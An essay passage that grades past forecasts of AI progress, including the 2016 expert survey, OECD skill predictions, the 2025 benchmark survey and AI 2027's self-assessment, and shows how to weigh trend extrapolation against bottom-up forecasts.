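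The researchers' dates for particular tasks were less useful. When Levermore shuffled the dates among the tasks, the score worsened to 0.31, which he took as slight evidence that the researchers knew which areas would progress fastest. But he shuffled them only once, and the average over all possible shuffles is about 0.27. A forecaster who gave every task the same 28% chance (nine in 32) would have scored 0.22, almost as good as the researchers. Levermore's method rounds most of their probabilities down, which counts against them, but interpolating linearly between their dates also gives them 0.22.

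When some tasks arrive earlier than forecast and others later, the errors mostly cancel out in a count of completed tasks, but not in a forecast for a job that has to wait for its last task.

Some of the verdicts are open to dispute. Levermore's own 90% range for the number of feasible tasks was 7 to 15. Within days of publishing, he changed his verdicts on StarCraft and on whether AI could explain its game play, which moved the score from 0.19 to 0.21. A commenter on *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* argued that the explanation task should count as achieved, citing a Meta system that negotiated with people in the board game Diplomacy and a chess game in which ChatGPT explained its moves well until it began making illegal ones. The definition of "feasible" also makes some verdicts difficult, because a laboratory might have been able to master Angry Birds within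 a year even if none had tried.

The grades stop in February 2023, and a new grading would be a much better test. Among the researchers who gave dates, the median date by which AI had even odds of success was mid-2026 or earlier for 28 of the 32 tasks. Some of the later dates already look wrong. The researchers gave AI even odds of winning the Putnam, a mathematics competition for North American undergraduates, by 2051. That date is probably decades too late, since AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025.

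### How the wording changed the dates

AI Impacts asked researchers in two ways when AI would be able to do a task. Some gave the year by which there was a 50% chance that the task would be feasible, and others gave the chance that it would be feasible within a certain number of years. When the task was producing a top-forty song, the first group's answers implied a 50% chance within ten years, while the second group's put it at 27.5%. The two answers would agree if people had settled opinions.

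In *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues found a similar effect in a 2019 survey of 296 researchers. Those who gave years for fixed probabilities expected human-level machine intelligence 57% sooner than those who gave probabilities for fixed years. If asking for probabilities produced a wait of 40 years, asking for years would produce about 17. The effect is less consistent for individual tasks. Levermore checked ten and found that asking for probabilities gave later dates for five, the same dates for three and earlier ones for two.

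In the same 2019 survey, the even-odds date for an AI-written bestseller was 2034, down from 2059 in the first survey only three years earlier. The date for human-level machine intelligence hardly changed, from 2058 to 2060. The researchers may have had good reasons for revising one forecast so much more than the other, since writing a bestseller is a small part of what people can do, but a bottom-up forecaster should be able to state those reasons.

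Even the 2059 date depends on how the answers are combined. Zhang and colleagues fitted a probability curve to each person's answers and then took a typical curve. In Levermore's table, which uses only the people who gave years, the median wait for a bestseller is 30 years, which gives a date of 2046. A forecaster can guard against the wording effect by answering both versions of a question and resolving any difference before using either number.

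### The adult tests of 2026

In 2021 an OECD panel of 11 computer scientists judged whether AI could already answer each literacy and numeracy question in an international survey of adult skills, and whether it would be able to by 2026. Most thought AI could already answer about 80% of the literacy questions. Four specialists in mathematical reasoning joined the panel for numeracy in 2022, and most of the experts thought AI could already answer about two thirds of those questions. The OECD reports that the experts expected AI to solve both tests completely by 2026.

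That forecast is weaker than it sounds. The OECD counted a question as solvable if more experts said yes than no, so 100% means that every question met that threshold, not that the experts were confident of a perfect score. If AI had a 99% chance of answering each of 50 questions correctly, every expert could reasonably say yes to all of them, but the chance of a perfect score would be only 61% if the results were independent.

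There seems to be no published test of a current model on these questions. The OECD's *Putting AI to the test* compares GPT models with 15-year-olds, but on a different test. AI's later results in mathematics make the forecast plausible, but some questions use images, graphs and tables, and a model that misread one graph would not get a perfect score.

In 2016, three experts also predicted what AI would be able to do in 2026. They expected it to answer 80% of the hardest literacy questions and 40% of the hardest numeracy questions. If current systems can answer all of these questions, the forecasts were 20 and 60 percentage points too low. But these three were the most sceptical members of the 2016 panel about numeracy. The full panel already rated the AI of 2016 above the 40% that the three expected for 2026.

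The panels also had trouble agreeing on what AI could already do. The numeracy rating fell by 14 points between 2016 and 2021, although AI had not become worse at mathematics. Some experts in 2021 imagined a separate program for each kind of question, while others imagined one general system and gave lower ratings. One expert's average rating fell from 70% to 2% for this reason. An error of that size in judging present ability can easily be larger than the progress being forecast.

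### A year ahead on benchmarks

The 2025 survey had clearer questions and a shorter horizon. Its median forecasts were almost exactly right for RE-Bench and FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. They were too high for SWE-bench Verified, which tests systems on fixing real software. They were too low for OSWorld, which covers simple computer use, and especially for Cybench, a set of cybersecurity puzzles.

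The participants' forecasts were less accurate for outcomes other than benchmark scores. They underestimated AI companies' revenue by almost half. They expected 2% of Americans to name computers or technology as the country's most important problem, but only about 0.6% did. They gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its risk rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats from medium to high, which it did. According to Epoch AI, many of them doubted that models could give non-experts meaningful help with such weapons.

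The AI Digest recruited most of the participants through its newsletter and social media, so they don't represent AI researchers in general. Half of the participants expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. Epoch AI found that those who expected this by 2030 were about as accurate over one year as those who expected it later. One-year accuracy may therefore help little in choosing between people who disagree about the next ten years.

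### *AI 2027*, graded by its authors

The AI Futures Project graded its 2025 predictions by pace, with 100% meaning that the world had progressed as fast as the scenario. The overall result was about 65%, but that figure depends on how the predictions are combined. Seven of the 15 were about computing power, so the graders averaged by category, which gave 58–66%. Averaging the 15 predictions individually gives 75%, and their median is 84%.

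They graded the growth of METR's 80% time horizon against two different forecasts, and both grades are correct. Growth was 104% of the pace in a typical run of their April 2025 model in which a superhuman coder arrived in March 2027, but only 66% of the pace on their published graph, which contained an error.

The most disputed grade is for uplift, which here covers AI research as a whole and not only coding. One of the graders explained in a comment at Second Thoughts that the grade was very low, at 17%, mostly because the group had changed its mind about the level of uplift. The group wrote *AI 2027* before METR published an experiment in which AI tools slowed programmers down, and it later lowered its estimate for early 2025. The AI Futures Project told a reader that its estimate for late 2025 was about the same as its original estimate for the start of that year. The low grade therefore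 reflects a mistaken starting point more than slow progress. The reader suspected that the new estimates were too low, and there isn't enough data to tell.

Later in 2026 the group graded the scenario again and estimated that progress was at roughly 70–90% of the scenario's pace. It had removed some older predictions, including those for mid-2025 benchmark scores. One of these was among the worst misses. The scenario predicted that the SWE-bench Verified score would rise by 13 points, but it rose by 2.5. Some of the improvement in the grade may come from removing these older predictions.

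The scenario's accuracy does not show how accurate each author's own forecast was. In AXRP's *50* (2026), a podcast interview, Lifland said that the overall timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median when they started writing. Lifland's own median for a superhuman coder was already 2030.

The graders used the pace to update the remaining dates. In *AI 2027*, AI goes from full automation of coding to superintelligence during 2027. They calculated that at 65% of the forecast pace, this would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029. Allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff moved the range to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. Anyone with a detailed forecast can do the same after a year or two. But the method assumes that every part of the forecast is off pace by the same factor. The 2025 predictions covered benchmark scores and revenue, while the later ones depend on how much AI speeds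 up its own development, which the first year's results could hardly test.

### How trends did on similar questions

When the AI Futures Project released its model in December 2025, its forecasters' best guess was that extrapolating quantitative trends had a better historical record than using intuition alone. This is plausible, but it doesn't show that trend extrapolation is better than bottom-up forecasting, which can also use trends.

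To compare the methods fairly, researchers would have to assign forecasters at random to one method or the other, give both groups the same questions and score the answers. The 2025 survey didn't do this, but a few dozen participants explained their reasoning, which gives some hints about how the methods compare.

Epoch AI thinks the Cybench forecasts were too low partly because forecasters relied on their sense that the benchmark was hard instead of extending its trend. They also expected companies to avoid reporting high scores, which might alarm the public. On SWE-bench Verified, forecasters reasoned from causes, arguing that reasoning models suited the tasks and that companies were training hard for this benchmark. Some also noted that scores usually rise quickly in the middle of their range. The median forecast was still 7 points too high.

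Trend extrapolation underestimated revenue growth. Many participants expected revenue to double or triple in a year, as it had before, but it grew almost fivefold. Although the survey had given them an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion, tripling the correct figure of about $6.4 billion would still have given only $19.2 billion.

METR's time horizon also grew faster than its published trend. Extending that trend from o3 gives about five hours for February 2026, less than half of the roughly 12 hours METR measured, though METR had revised its tasks and the margin of error was wide.

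An older forecast shows how the two methods can fail together. In 2020 the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra estimated how much computation it would take to match the human brain, and forecast when developers could afford it. She split the forecast into spending, the price of computation and improvements in algorithms, which she projected mostly by extending trends. Her median date for transformative AI was about 2050. According to a later review by the blogger Scott Alexander, quoted in a reader's comment on *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, she was close on spending and price but far too low on algorithms, which improved by about 200% a year instead of 30%. Over five years, 200% a year gives a 243-fold improvement, while 30% gives less than fourfold.

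Cotra took the 30% rate mainly from a study of one image-recognition system. Researchers later found that the rate varies greatly with the difficulty of the task, and that the most advanced AI was improving much faster. Splitting the forecast let critics see which number was wrong and correct it without starting again, although it didn't prevent the error.

### The forecasts people remember

All these comparisons are vulnerable to selection bias, because people remember forecasts that came true. In 2021 Kokotajlo wrote *What 2026 Looks Like*, a year-by-year forecast of AI's next five years. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* says he "got it all right", then lists exceptions. He expected the United States to restrict chip exports to China in 2024 and AI to beat people at Diplomacy in 2025, but both happened in 2022. The rise in AI propaganda he expected didn't happen. The forecast was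 still impressive, but many people wrote about the future of AI in 2021, and readers singled this one out after seeing how events turned out.

Trend forecasts have the same problem. The AI Futures Project thinks early forecasts based on computing power have a surprisingly good record, and cites Hans Moravec, Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg. Around 2000, Kurzweil and Legg forecast AGI for the late 2020s, which many people now find plausible. In 1988, Moravec gave the date as 2010, which he later changed to 2040.

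Collections that include failed predictions give a better picture. *2025 in AI predictions* lists Elon Musk's prediction that AI would probably be smarter than any single person by the end of 2025, and judges it mostly false. Another entry gave a 60% chance that a particular series of OpenAI models would solve one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics that year, which didn't happen. But the compiler still chose which predictions to include, and compilers are more likely to notice striking claims than careful ones.

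It is better to choose the questions before anyone knows the answers, so that no one can select only the forecasts that came true. In 2019 Open Philanthropy commissioned 111 questions about AI from the forecasting site Metaculus. Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, analysed the 69 that had clear answers by June 2023. Those 69 may over-represent questions about the near future. The problem is worse for long forecasts, because their most important claims are often the last to be graded. *Situational awareness a two year scorecard*, which grades a well-known 2024 essay, still lists the essay's prediction about AI doing a researcher's work by 2027 as open.

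### When the parts and the trend disagree

Suppose the question is whether, by the end of 2028, AI will be able to finish month-long software projects inside a company from a vague description. One forecaster works from the parts and gets 20%. Another extends METR's time horizon, allows a little for the difference between tests and real work, and gets 60%. They can combine the two with a weighted average:

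$$P = w\,P_{\text{trend}} + (1-w)\,P_{\text{parts}}$$

where $w$ is the weight on the trend. With equal weights, $P$ is 40%.

That is a reasonable number to use if they need one today, but it doesn't explain why they disagree. The second forecaster can fill in the first one's list with figures that multiply to about 60%. In this invented example, each figure is conditional on the earlier parts having succeeded.

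| Part | From the parts | Implied by the trend forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Finishes month-long projects with clear goals and automatic tests | 80% | 80% |
| Does so in a large company codebase | 70% | 90% |
| Works from a vague description | 45% | 90% |
| Costs less than engineers | 80% | 93% |
| **All four** | **20%** | **60%** |

The two forecasters agree about the trend itself. If the first forecaster adopted the second's figure for vague descriptions, the total would rise from 20% to 40%. Adopting the second's figure for codebases would raise it only to 26%, and the figure for cost only to 23%. They should therefore spend their time on vague descriptions.

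Next they need an observation that would change both their forecasts. Jurkovic's comparison of METR's tidier and messier tasks suggests looking at how many months later AI reaches the same success rate on the messier tasks. The forecasters might agree to measure this delay on long projects at the end of 2027. They also write down in advance that the delay has an 80% chance of being under a year if the trend forecaster is right about vague work, and a 30% chance if the other forecaster is right.

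Bayes' rule then gives the new weight on the trend:

$$w' = \frac{w\,a}{w\,a+(1-w)\,b}$$

where $a$ and $b$ are the chances that the trend forecaster's view and the other view gave to what they actually observe. If the delay is under a year, the weight on the trend rises from 50% to 73%, and the combined forecast rises from 40% to 49%. If the delay is longer, $a$ is 20% and $b$ is 70%. The weight then falls to 22% and the forecast to 29%. Agreeing on these numbers beforehand makes it harder for either forecaster to explain away a bad result.

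The first line of both columns comes from the same time-horizon data, so agreement between the two methods might have meant little. In 2026, Kokotajlo became somewhat more confident after three ways of extrapolating to an Automated Coder gave almost the same date, but he had chosen the inputs for all three. The project acknowledged that its forecasters might have been unconsciously biased towards their existing views, though they tried not to look at the results first.

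### Choosing the weights

The records above are too few to set exact weights, but they suggest when to move away from equal ones. A trend deserves more weight when it is long and steady, when scores on its test are still well below the maximum, and when the test measures what the forecast is about. The forecaster can check for steadiness by fitting the first and second halves of the series separately and comparing the dates they give. METR's three doubling times, from 89 to 196 days, give dates for the same milestone that span 17 months, so the time-horizon trend only partly passes this check. The forecast period should also be no longer than the period the series covers.

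A forecast built from the parts deserves more weight than the trend when the test is saturated or nearly so, when the field is new and has no series to extend, or when the question is about one particular task. For example, a general index of AI progress doesn't show when a robot will fold laundry. Judging the obstacles does address that question, although the researchers surveyed in 2016 gave it even odds by late 2021 or early 2022 and were too optimistic. Of the eight tasks to which they gave at least even odds, AI could do only four on time, so a date for a single task needs a wide range around it.

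Changing the weights often matters less than people expect. In the example, putting 75% of the weight on the trend instead of 50% raises the forecast from 40% to 50%. Resolving the dispute about vague descriptions could alone move the bottom-up forecast by 20 points.

The weights should also change as the evidence does. If a benchmark saturates, the forecaster can shift weight from the trend to the parts, then shift it back once a harder test has a few years of results. When new evidence affects one part, such as a fall in running costs, the forecaster should change that part and recalculate, because adjusting only the total hides the reason for the change. It also helps to save each version with its date and exact wording, and to ask someone who didn't make the forecast to grade it.
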